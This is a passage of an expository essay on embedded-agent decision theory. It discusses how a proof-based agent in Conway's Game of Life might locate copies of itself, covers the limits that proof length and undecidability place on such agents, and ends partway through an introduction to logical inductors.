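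Suppose the region is an exact copy of the agent. Influences in Life travel at most one cell per step, so if the copy and the original have identical surroundings to a distance of m cells, they will stay identical for at least m steps. One can prove this by induction on the number of steps, without knowing what the pattern computes. An exact copy with enough matching space around it passes all of the tests. However, the pattern test is too strict when taken literally, since it would reject a copy rotated by 90 degrees. Life's rule treats all four directions alike, so the rotated copy runs just as well.

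Suppose the region runs a program that has the same output as A but is written differently. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a decision procedure would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. The pattern test would not detect such a program. The encoding test might detect a direct translation, but not a program that reaches the same answer by another method. The output test detects both. UDT needs this because a predictor that works out A() by a different method fills the boxes in the same way.

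But the output test is too permissive. If A() happens to be 10, a glider gun that sends the signal for 10 regardless of what any agent decides also passes. The encoding test has a similar weakness if it puts no limits on the translation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the claim that a waterfall computes the same thing as a program that plays chess. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks the claim is meaningful only if the translation between the two uses methods too weak to play chess on their own, because otherwise the translation does all the work of playing chess.

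One could strengthen the output test by requiring PA to prove that the region's output equals A(). This excludes the gun for agents that have oracles and follow the chicken rule. PA proves that the gun sends a 10, so if it also proved that the gun's signal equals A(), it would prove A() = 10, which the chicken rule prevents. But an agent inside Life is an ordinary program. If it reaches a decision, a record of its run is a proof of what it decides, so PA proves that its output equals that of every gun that sends the same signal. Counting only short proofs might exclude the guns, but one would have to choose a maximum length that neither Life's rule nor the starting pattern determines.

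A copy that a stray glider is about to hit is harder to classify, because patterns in Life are fragile. A comment on *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* claims that no known structure is robust, and that even eaters work only when gliders strike them from certain directions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniel Dennett notes that statements about gliders and eaters need the word "usually", because debris can break these patterns, while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

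Suppose the copy needs 20,000 steps to reach a decision and the glider arrives after 10,000. The copy passes the pattern test at the start and the encoding test for half its run. It fails the output test if the wreckage sends no signal. Even then, we can't rule out a connection between the region and A, because the region may already have sent out intermediate results, and the shape of the wreckage may depend on what the program was doing when the glider arrived. If the glider arrives after 30,000 steps instead, the damage may not matter.

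Even an undamaged circuit needs a convention for when to read its output. In Carlini's AND gate, a few gliders escape just after one of the two inputs arrives, although the correct output is 0, so someone who reads the gate too early would get a 1.

A yes-or-no classification would also leave out things that aren't copies of the agent but that it should take into account because what they do depends on its decision. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. UDT's original formulation includes programs that return only the first bit of the agent's output.

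### Leaving the search to the proofs

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a proof-based agent doesn't need any of these criteria. They first consider a version of UDT that uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, and find it unclear how to build such a graph from a world model made of molecules. The proof-based version has no graph, and they write that its search for proofs "obviates the need to identify the agent in the environment". They claim that no matter how the agent is embedded in the world, some proof identifies it and describes what follows from its output.

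Here is how such a proof might go in Life. Suppose that a region runs A and then sends a glider along an upper path if the result is 10 and along a lower path if it is 5. A proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" could have these steps:

1. Prove by induction that after each tick of the region's clock, its cells encode the state of A's program after the same number of steps.
2. Conclude that at some step n, the glider leaves on the upper path if A() = 10 and on the lower path if A() = 5.
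3. Assume that A() = 10, so that the glider takes the upper path.
4. Apply Life's rule from step n onwards and read off the utility.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to replacing the call to A with 10 in the earlier examples. Steps 1 and 2 are new, and they locate the agent. They also show why a proof-based agent doesn't have to decide whether a damaged copy still counts as a copy. If a stray glider hits the region, the induction in step 1 holds only up to that moment, and the rest of the proof has to track what the debris does.

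A participant in the early forum discussions of UDT applied the theory to a more extreme case, in which a Life grid starts from some simple configuration and, after a very long time, evolution and natural selection produce a structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code. According to the comment, this is enough for the versions of UDT that use logic, and the earlier, informal version with probabilities wouldn't even require equivalence. Conway thought something similar was probable: that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would eventually emerge in a large enough random Life grid. Nobody would have designed such an agent, and its boundaries would be no clearer than an animal's.

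In a later exchange, the forum user reavowed wanted to define "what would happen if A returned 1" by replacing A with a program that returns 1 and running the altered world. This avoids assuming that A() has two values at once. But the definition must not allow people to rewrite the world freely before making the replacement. Suppose that the world program B returns 7 and doesn't mention A, and that A() is in fact 10. The program that returns 7 + k × (A() − 10) is equivalent to B for every number k. But if we replace A() with 1, it returns 7 − 9k, which can be any number we like, depending on k. reavowed therefore suggested replacing only those subprograms of B itself that are provably equivalent to A. A world that contains no such subprogram would then stay the same.

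Another user replied by asking what counts as a subprogram if the world is a grid of cells, as in Life. The user also asked whether a definition in terms of cells would capture the subprograms of programs run by computers inside the grid. The metapixel shows that there may be several such layers. In response, reavowed agreed that the problem was deep and did not claim to have solved it, but denied that the proposal had introduced it. An agent that uses functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, would also have to identify where a Life simulation computes its decision.

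The question is more damaging to a theory based on substitution than to one based on proof, because substitution cannot begin until someone has defined the parts to replace. A search for proofs is fully defined even if nobody can say what a subprogram is, but it isn't guaranteed to find a proof. Soares and Fallenstein assert that a suitable proof exists without deriving this claim from any property of the world.

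Soares and Fallenstein also question what deserves to be called an agent. Their algorithm can evaluate the options of any program, not just its own. Suppose that a program always returns "Low", although "High" would yield 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would yield 3, and the algorithm may recommend "Med". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. Many patterns in Life are like this rock. For example, a square of four live cells with nothing near it never changes, and PA can prove this. A proof-based theory gives no useful answer about what would happen if such a pattern did something else.

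### Cause and effect among the cells

A causal model, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, is a different way to describe what depends on what in such a world. One finds the effect of an action by setting its node to a new value and following the arrows. In a forum discussion, Fallenstein suggested that an agent may not need to assume causality as a basic principle, because if it reasons about a cellular automaton with ordinary probabilities, its uncertainty about the cells will take the form of a causal model.

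The construction starts with a uniform probability distribution over all possible histories of a finite block of cells, including histories that violate the rule. The agent then conditions on the rule, which eliminates those histories, and on what it knows about the edge cells and the starting state. If the edge cells are fixed, the probability of a history is the probability of its starting state multiplied by one factor for each cell at each later step. The factor is 1 if the cell's state follows from its neighbourhood at the previous step and 0 otherwise. This product has the form of a causal model in which a cell's neighbourhood at one step causes its state at the next. Storing the distribution as a table of all histories would be very inefficient, so the causal model is useful as a compressed description of it.

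Another participant objected that a probability distribution doesn't determine the direction of the causal arrows. A chain in which a causes b and b causes c can have the same probabilities as one in which c causes b and b causes a. Fallenstein answered by imagining an apparatus that reaches through a third dimension into a two-dimensional slice of cells and changes one of them. An agent could condition on the apparatus doing this and get the right predictions without a separate notion of intervention.

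Life's rule is also irreversible, since each pattern determines the next one but not the previous one. Aaronson, in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, points out that a single live cell surrounded by dead ones disappears at once and leaves no trace, so no machine outside the region could find out that it had existed. Unless an agent inside Life knows the starting pattern, it therefore can't always discover what a distant region used to contain, let alone whether the region contained a copy of the agent.

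The other participant also objected that at the level of single cells there are no agents that act on their surroundings, and therefore no interventions and no causality. Both appear only in a coarser description. Fallenstein's graph for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps has about a billion nodes, none of them labelled as an action, so someone would first have to choose the nodes that make up the agent's output. Changing those nodes would not change a distant copy's output, because no arrow leads from one to the other. An agent that used this graph to choose would therefore reason like a causal decision theorist and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The graph describes how influences spread through the grid, but the connection between two copies of A is logical and would need its own node.

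### A world whose rule mentions agents

Botworld, a cellular automaton that MIRI published in 2014 as a test world for self-modifying agents, avoids much of this difficulty by design. Its squares can hold robots and items, and the state of a square includes the contents of each robot's memory. At every step, each robot's program runs for a limited time and leaves a command in an output register, such as to move, pick up an item or inspect another robot. Because the robots' computations are part of the world, a robot can read another's program or destroy the machine that runs it. Researchers can write decision problems in Botworld and run robots programmed to face them.

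However, Botworld's update rule itself refers to robots, registers and commands, so one can point to the part that runs a robot's program, as one could point to the call to A in the earlier examples. Botworld therefore suits the study of agents that others can inspect or damage, but it is a poor test of whether an agent can find itself in a world with no labels. Its labels are still incomplete, because the rule doesn't mark two robots as equivalent when their programs differ but always issue the same command.

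### Which programs a world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a newer theory of embedded agents. Its developers try to define mathematically which programs a world runs, and they object to theories that place the agent outside the world. The laws of physics give no observer a special place, so such theories need additional "bridge rules" to connect physical states to the agent's observations and actions. The developers suspect these rules would take longer to state than the laws themselves. In Life, they would be much longer. Life's own rule takes three sentences, and specifying which cells run A and which gliders carry its output would take far more.

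A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. The bridge transform determines from a hypothesis which facts about those outputs are physically manifest, or roughly, which programs the world runs. Intuitively, a program's output is manifest if the physical state depends on it. Suppose that, according to the hypothesis, a glider takes the upper path if A() = 10 and the lower path if A() = 5. A() can then be read from the state of the grid, so the world runs A. If a gun fires along the upper path in either case, the path carries no information about A(), so the gun doesn't count as running A. Differently written programs need no special treatment, because a hypothesis can link their outputs.

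This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the outputs, meaning that it considers a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves. If the agent already knows what 2 + 2 is, the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. Ordinary probabilities give a similarly useless result, in which more or less every program is always running. The agent must also have Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions.

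The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world, however miserable, can never make things worse overall. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so a reader asked how the theory could model human beings. One of its developers answered "I don't know" before listing several possibilities, and a year after publication still considered this the strongest objection.

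The bridge transform solves only part of the problem for an agent in Life. Given a hypothesis that links programs' outputs to the cells, it determines which programs the world runs. An agent that starts with only Life's rule, a starting pattern and its own source code still has to establish that link.

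## Why the proofs may be out of reach in such a world

By the end of 2018, Slepnev thought that modal UDT had gone as far as it could. He wrote in a comment on the forum post *A simple approach to 5-and-10* that "our world doesn't look like a modal formula, it's more like a cellular automaton", and gave this as the reason for the research on logical inductors. Another participant asked whether one could formalise the failure with a problem as simple as choosing between five and ten dollars. Slepnev answered the participant's other points but not this one.

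He gave no premises for his claim, and nobody seems to have published the argument in full. One can assemble it from known facts about automata and from remarks in related discussions:

1. A provability-based agent chooses well only if it finds informative action conditionals.
2. To prove such a conditional, it must either compute the world step by step or use a general theorem about patterns of cells.
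3. Computing the world to a point after its own decision generally takes more steps than the agent has.
4. General theorems that would shorten the work are often unavailable.

If all this is true, the agent often has nothing to rank.

Here, an action conditional is informative if its proof does not rely on which action the agent actually takes. Without such conditionals, Slepnev's 2011 algorithm gives up and modal UDT takes its default action. The post by cousin_it suggests calling a problem "fair" if every action provably leads to some outcome, and adds that these are exactly the problems on which the approach obviously gives the right answer. The theory gives no guarantee for other problems.

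The second premise reflects the fact that a cellular-automaton world consists only of a rule and a starting pattern. A proof about a later cell therefore has to apply the rule, either one cell at a time or through a theorem that covers many steps at once. The agent can't compute its own region, because the simulation would include itself and would have to finish before it finished. It needs a theorem there, such as the one, proved by induction, that a region runs A. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein similarly notes that, for agents with limited proof lengths, the universe may run the agent, but the agent can't just run the universe and must reason about it abstractly.

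### What it costs to compute a cell

For any particular cell at any particular time, there is a proof of its state in PA, because one can calculate the state by applying the rule a finite number of times, and the record of that calculation is a proof. Undecidability results about automata therefore do not apply to questions such as whether a certain cell will be live after a million steps. The proof could still be out of reach if the calculation takes too long.

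Take a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two nearest neighbours. To find the state of one cell at time t, we need the states of three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on back to the starting row, which we already know. The number of updates is

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2t − 1) = t².

A thousand steps take a million updates, and a million steps take a trillion.

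In Life, each cell depends on a block of three by three cells, so the numbers in the sum are squares:

1² + 3² + 5² + … + (2t − 1)² = t(4t² − 1)/3.

This is about 4t³/3, or more than a billion billion updates for a million steps.

The same formula limits the agent's own thinking. Suppose that an agent in Life starts to deliberate at step 0 and announces its decision through the state of one cell at step T. No influence travels faster than one cell per step, so the decision can depend on at most T(4T² − 1)/3 updates. If the utility depends on one cell at a later step t, computing that cell directly takes t(4t² − 1)/3 updates, which is about eight times as many when t is twice T. The agent would run out of time even if each update of its hardware could reproduce a whole update of the world. Computers made of gliders are far less efficient than that, since one of Carlini's logic gates occupies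 72,900 cells.

Dennett makes the point informally in a discussion of Life that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Someone who predicts the grid cell by cell will always be right, but the grid will have passed the state she is predicting before she finishes.

These figures count every cell that could affect the outcome, although many of those cells may be dead and stay dead. The figures therefore measure the computation that one method needs, and a cleverer method may need much less.

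### When there are short cuts

The row of students with hats shows how much computation a shortcut can save. Under their rule, a student wears a hat to the next class if the number of hats on her two neighbours is odd. Her left neighbour's hat depended in the same way on the student herself and the student two places to her left, and her right neighbour's hat depended on the student herself and the student two places to her right. She is therefore counted twice, which doesn't affect whether the total is odd, so her hat depends only on what the students two places away from her wore two classes earlier.

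Applying the same reasoning to jumps of two classes shows that a student's hat depends on the students four places away four classes earlier. The pattern holds for every power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so seven jumps cover a million classes. Each jump doubles the number of students we have to consider, which makes 2⁷ = 128. To find out whether a student in an endless row wears a hat a million classes after the first, we can therefore check 128 particular students in the first class instead of computing a trillion updates. The student wears a hat if an odd number of those 128 did.

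The encyclopedia lists this rule, Rule 90, among those with seemingly chaotic behaviour. So a pattern that looks chaotic may still have a short cut.

Life has shortcuts as well. A glider on an otherwise empty grid moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. Crutchfield and Mitchell's particles are a shortcut for their one-dimensional automaton.

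But a theorem about gliders holds only if nothing hits the glider. A proof can't rely on Dennett's word "usually", so it needs a condition that the agent can check. Since influences travel at most one cell per step, the glider will arrive safely after m steps if all cells within m cells of its destination, apart from the glider's own, are dead at the start. For a thousand steps, the agent must check about four million cells, whereas the direct computation takes more than a billion updates. In a crowded part of the grid, however, the agent will find live cells and must then work out what they do.

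According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Wolfram regards Life as algorithmically irreducible, meaning that no algorithm can predict the outcome without in effect running the automaton. This is because Life can run any program, so a general short cut for Life would be a short cut for computation in general. This rules out a method that saves time on every pattern, but a particular pattern may still have a short cut, as the glider does. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about how often short cuts are missing, which depends on the world. Theorems should be fairly easy to find in a grid that contains only Carlini's circuits, which he designed to keep their signals apart, and rare in a grid full of random debris.

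### Two doors

A variant of the five-and-ten problem shows what happens to an agent without a shortcut. In this variant, U contains the starting state of a row of cells whose rule has no known shortcut. U runs the row for a million steps and looks at the middle cell. If the cell is live, U puts the ten-dollar bill behind the left door and the five-dollar bill behind the right door. If it is dead, U puts them the other way round. U then runs A and returns the value of the bill behind the door that A chooses.

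Suppose the ten is behind the left door. PA proves "A() = left implies U() = 10", and the proof isn't spurious, because it doesn't use what the agent chooses. However, it contains a trillion updates. An agent with time for only a billion can prove that each door yields either 5 or 10, but not which. Slepnev's algorithm, with its search limited to that time, doesn't find either door's utility and gives up. Modal UDT with the same limit opens whichever door is its default.

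In another comment on cousin_it's post, Demski notes that exact expected values are often intractable, and suggests that the agent look for lower bounds instead. This is an improvement, since it is often easier to prove a lower bound on what an action yields than to prove the exact amount. If a middle door always had seven dollars behind it, the agent could prove a lower bound of 7 for that door and 5 for the other two, and would choose the middle door. With only the original two doors, both lower bounds are 5, so the agent still falls back on its default.

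### Questions that no proof settles

The question about the doors has an answer in PA, but it takes too long to find. For questions about what will *eventually* happen in an automaton, no fixed number of steps is sure to be enough. No algorithm can determine for every Life pattern whether it will eventually die out.

*The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1997) proves a similar result for a model from game theory. Each cell of a grid is a player with a fixed strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It plays an endless game against each of its eight neighbours and adds up its average payoffs. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If any neighbour has a higher total, the cell adopts the strategy of the neighbour with the highest total.

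The outcome depends on exactly how the strategies are arranged. Grim placed eight simple strategies at random on a 64-by-64 grid. One of them, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It had taken over the entire grid by the twenty-second generation. On another grid with the same proportions of the eight strategies, two uncooperative strategies quickly reached an equilibrium in which tit for tat survived only in scattered patches.

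Grim then proved that no algorithm can determine, for every finite arrangement of strategies in a given infinite background, whether a single strategy will keep conquering territory for ever. The proof has three steps.

1. He constructs strategies that behave like the parts of an electrical circuit. One acts as wire, one as background, and two as the head and tail of an electron that moves along the wire. With these he builds logic gates and, given an infinite grid, computers that can run any program.
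2. He adds a "strategy bomb", a block of nine cells with an aggressive strategy inside a protective border. A pulse along a wire breaks the border, and the aggressive strategy then spreads without limit.
3. Suppose that some algorithm could foresee conquest. One of Grim's computers could run it and set off the bomb exactly when the algorithm predicts that there will be no conquest. Given its own description as input, this arrangement would lead to conquest exactly if it did not. So there is no such algorithm.

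Grim's result also limits what PA can prove. If PA is sound and settles every question of this kind, an algorithm could answer them all by searching through the proofs in order, but Grim shows that no such algorithm exists. So if PA is sound, there are arrangements for which it proves neither that one strategy will conquer nor that none will. An agent whose utility depended on whether a strategy conquers in such an arrangement might find no action conditionals, however long it searched.

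This supports the argument less than it may seem to. The decision problems discussed so far never raise such a question, because U runs for a fixed number of steps and returns a number. Grim's players also don't choose by reasoning about the grid, so his theorem limits only people who want a method of predicting the model that works for every arrangement. Grim writes that the result no more dooms the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model than undecidability in arithmetic dooms ordinary arithmetic.

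The theorem also requires an infinite grid. A finite grid with a deterministic rule has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and running it long enough will show what happens. That may take very long, since even a 64 by 64 Life grid has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states. Grim mentions a related result for finite grids, that a certain question is NP-complete, so a fast general method for answering it would show that P = NP. This result is closer to the difficulty that an agent with limited time faces.

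Conway had already proved Life undecidable by the same general strategy, but he chose Life's rules for that purpose. Grim's result is more surprising, since economists and biologists were using the Prisoner's Dilemma because it looked simple.

### Proofs that tell the agent nothing

An agent with more time would find more proofs, but many of them would be useless. Suppose an ordinary program in Life chooses between the two bills, takes the ten, and gets 10. One can run the grid to the end, so PA proves both A() = 10 and U() = 10. Since PA then proves that the agent does not take the five, it also proves that taking the five implies U() = 0, U() = 5 and U() = 1,000,000.

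Slepnev raised this problem in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He wrote that in a computable universe, silly conditionals about actions an agent doesn't take are provable as well as true, and that nobody can say exactly how they differ from the serious ones.

Soares and Fallenstein claim that some proof will always identify the agent and describe what follows from its output. In an ordinary automaton, there is such a proof for every action, but for actions the agent doesn't take, there is also a proof of every rival description. So the existence of a proof is of little use unless the agent can find a proof of the right description before it finds the others.

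Limited time gives an agent some protection. If it records its own run step by step, it can't finish the record before the run ends, so it can't discover in this way which actions it won't take. But limited time does not protect it from spurious proofs based on Löb's theorem, which can be short because they rely on the structure of the agent's code and don't require running it.

### Why an oracle does not help

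An agent in an ordinary automaton can't solve the problem of time with a provability oracle, which finds a proof of any length at once. An ordinary computer with enough memory can run a finite Life pattern for any number of steps. If some pattern could correctly determine whether any given statement is provable, a computer could do so too by running the pattern, and no computer can.

Suppose instead that the oracle is outside the grid and sends advice to an agent inside it. If the agent ignores the advice, it is an ordinary program and PA proves what it will do. The oracle will then report, correctly, that taking the five provably leads to 0 and provably leads to 1,000,000. If the agent acts on the advice, what happens in the grid depends on the oracle, so the grid no longer follows an ordinary local rule.

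In Slepnev's 2011 model, the chicken rule is possible only because PA can't prove all of the oracle's answers, and so can't prove what the agent will do. An ordinary program that always reaches a decision can't follow that rule unless proof length is limited, because PA proves which actions the program won't take, and the rule would require it to take one of them. The same problem arises in an ordinary automaton, which is deterministic and has no oracle, so PA can prove what an agent inside it will do.

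One can change the world so that it contains the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which develops a foundation for game theory using oracle machines, describes an agent in a probabilistic cellular automaton whose laws are specified in terms of the oracle. The agent has a model of what would follow if the output signal of its decision-making component were replaced by 0 or by 1, and it chooses the action with the higher expected utility, without looking for proofs about its actions. This setting is coherent, but it requires assuming both the physics and the model of the consequences.

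A participant in the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10* proposed a similar setup in Life, with access points to a provability oracle scattered across the grid and two agents, one wanting as many gliders as possible and the other as many honeycombs. The participant asked whether the agents would fight, or compromise because war in Life turns everything into debris. Slepnev expected that neither agent could predict the other, so both would find too few conditionals to choose an action. He wrote that modal UDT is "single player only", and he thought people should abandon the hope that a theory for one agent would yield game theory without further work.

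The participant disagreed and pointed to the work on FairBot, in which proofs do lead two programs to cooperate. The participant thought the difficulty for the gliders and honeycombs was agreeing on which division of the grid would count as mutual cooperation, which game theory doesn't answer either.

### Searching for proofs with a limit

If oracles are unavailable, the obvious alternative is a program that searches for proofs up to some maximum length. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what happens to results like FairBot's under this change. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he points out that agents that act on whether a statement is provable at all are "not even Turing machines", since no Turing machine can decide this for every statement. MIRI recounts that some readers of the original results had raised the same concern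 and worried that not all of the results would carry over to finite computations.

Several people told Critch that they expected the limited versions to cooperate too. He had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he was a little suspicious, since the reason people don't write up a result is sometimes that it is false. He then found a proof himself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) contains a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, and *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019) applies it to formal proof systems such as theorem provers and software that verifies other software. If FairBot searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, two copies still cooperate as long as k is large enough.

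This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that proofs about other agents are useful only with an oracle. It also shows that predicting a computation can take much less time than running it. Suppose that FairBot searches all texts in a two-symbol alphabet, shortest first, until it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the shortest proof has n symbols, FairBot must first reject every shorter text, and there are about 2ⁿ of those. A proof of n symbols therefore predicts the result of a search through about 2ⁿ texts. If n is 100, the search is far too long for any computer, but the proof would fit on a few lines.

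However, each FairBot receives the other's source code, and the proof starts from that code. In Life, an agent would first have to prove that some distant pattern runs FairBot and that no debris will reach the pattern before it decides. The theorem removes the need for an oracle but does not shorten these proofs.

Spurious proofs can also arise through a limited form of Löb's theorem, which can lead an agent with limited search to take the five. As a defence, *A simple approach to 5-and-10* proposes an agent that looks for all functions f for which it can prove U() = f(A()), assigns each action the highest utility that any of these functions gives it, and takes the action with the highest result. The true function is among those it finds. A false one could mislead the agent only by assigning a worse action at least as much utility as the best action really yields. The agent would then take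 the worse action and get less than f assigned to it, so the proved statement U() = f(A()) would be false.

This works if the agent considers all proofs, which requires an oracle. If it stops at the first function it finds, the original problem returns. If it considers all proofs up to some maximum length, nobody knows whether the problem returns, according to a comment on the post.

### Is the theory at fault or the approximation?

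A defender of provability-based decision theory can accept much of this and still deny that the theory has failed. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, even though no player can work through all the continuations. Similarly, the defender might say, the honest proof about the two doors determines that the left door is the right choice, and an agent that misses the proof has only run out of time.

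Slepnev made a similar remark in a 2017 comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017). The post describes an agent that uses learned probabilities instead of proofs and may keep taking the five forever. Slepnev noted that an agent with an oracle, or one defined in modal logic, avoids this mistake even without a chicken rule. The problem therefore seemed to him to be "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated".

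This defence seems right for the doors, because U's code separates the choice from everything else and the honest proof exists. It is less convincing for an agent that is itself a pattern of cells. A chess player who thinks for longer gets closer to the best move, because the position doesn't change while they think. An agent in Life that thinks for longer also decides later, and has to predict a world that has had more time to develop. More importantly, it is unclear what ideal such an agent is supposed to approximate. In an ordinary automaton, PA proves every possible outcome for each action the agent doesn't take, so "the action with the best provable result" no longer picks out the right choice.

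Sam Eisenstat, another participant in the discussion, agreed with Slepnev about the example in the post and thought that ideas from provability could repair it. But he said that the example was mainly an illustration, and that the research is meant for decision problems in which the agent can't prove statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", at least with the computing power it has, and has to rely on inductive generalisations instead. He would have liked to carry over more ideas from modal UDT, but this seemed to him a different kind of problem that would require new ones.

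The doors are a problem of this kind if the agent faces them repeatedly. Suppose it has made the choice a thousand times, with a new starting row each time, and has always learned afterwards which door had the ten dollars behind it. 900 times, it was the left door. In the version with a middle door, the agent that looks for provable lower bounds takes the seven dollars every time. An agent that generalised from its experience would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.50 dollars from the left door, and it could open that door without proving anything about the row of cells.

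## Logical inductors: probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that expects $9.50 from the left door needs a probability for a statement it has not proved, and a proof search can't supply one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that when FairBot searches with a limit, it either finds the proof or doesn't. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to a statement that is still unproved, and describes it in essentially the form it had in 2016.

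The theory adapts Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too strict when the bets are about logic, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the other person doesn't can buy a bet on it for less than its full value. Nobody with limited time to think can rule this out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers whose time is also limited. Such a bookmaker may win some money, but the winnings must not grow without limit unless the bookmaker also risks unlimited losses.

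### Prices, traders and worlds

Imagine a market that opens once a day. For every statement φ in the language of PA, it trades shares that are worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1, and we can read it as a probability. If the price is 0.30, anyone may buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The theory adds the following definitions:

- A deductive process is a program that reveals a growing set of statements. In the standard example, the set for day n contains everything that PA proves in at most n characters.
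- A world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything revealed so far true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which statements to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if some polynomial in n, such as n³, limits its running time on day n.
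- A trader exploits the market if the total value of its cash and shares, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A market is a logical inductor if a program can compute its prices and no efficient trader exploits it.

Plausible worlds need not be consistent with PA. On an early day, the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others, because no proof has appeared yet. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the deductive process produces more theorems.

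A trader can profit from statements that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process reveals "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

Traders must also satisfy a continuity condition, which prevents a tiny change in price from turning a large purchase into a large sale. Without it, a trader could exploit a statement that says its own price today is below 0.50. The trader would buy a share at any price below 0.50, where the statement is true, and sell one at 0.50 or above, where it is false, and so would profit at every price. If the amount traded instead varies continuously with the price, there is a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it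 sells where it does nothing.

### One trade in numbers

Suppose that a new statement appears each day, that its price on that day is always $0.30, and that 60% of the statements turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share of each pays $30 for every hundred shares and eventually receives about $60. Its gain on a thousand shares is about $300, and this gain grows without limit if it keeps buying.

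The trader must also limit its possible losses. If each proof or disproof appears ten days after the purchase, the trader never has more than about ten unsettled shares, which cost $3. But suppose the nth statement isn't settled until day n². By day 10,000, the trader has bought 10,000 shares, and only the first hundred statements have been settled. The other 9,900 shares cost $2,970 and are worth nothing in the least favourable plausible world. This possible loss grows without limit, so a trader who buys every day doesn't exploit the market.

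A more patient trader buys one share and waits for the answer before it buys the next. If it starts on day 2, it buys again on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It makes money very slowly, but the criterion has no deadline, and the trader never has more than 30 cents in unsettled shares.

However, the patient trader buys only a few of the statements, and those might all be false even if 60% of the whole sequence is true. So we have to assume that the statements it buys are also true 60% of the time in the long run. Its running total then has a lowest point but no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. Under this assumption, a logical inductor can't keep the price at 0.30. It can't keep it at 0.75 either, because a patient seller would receive 75 cents per share and pay out 60 cents on average.

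### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day it sets the prices as follows.

1. List the traders. Since no program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, the algorithm pairs each program with a polynomial time limit and stops it when the limit runs out. On day n, it uses the first n traders in the list.
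2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that reduces its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than b dollars in some plausible world.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has its trades multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink so quickly that the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever world is the true one.

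The combined trader's gains in step 4 add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days. Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be limited, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to make all the same trades, and that copy would gain without limit. The copy has a fixed share in the combined trader, and all the other copies together lose at most $2, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

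Step 4 relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for turning one list of prices between 0 and 1 into another leaves at least one list unchanged. The rule here raises the price of each statement by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. If the trader would still buy shares of a statement at the unchanged prices, the price of that statement must already be 1, and nobody can gain by paying $1 for something worth at most $1. If the trader would still sell, the price must be 0, and the sale brings in nothing.

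For example, suppose the combined trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares of a statement when the price is p. It buys 3 shares at 0.30 and sells 1.5 at 0.75. At 0.60 it doesn't trade, so the rule leaves that price unchanged. The theorem doesn't give a general way to find such prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list that is close enough.

### What the criterion implies

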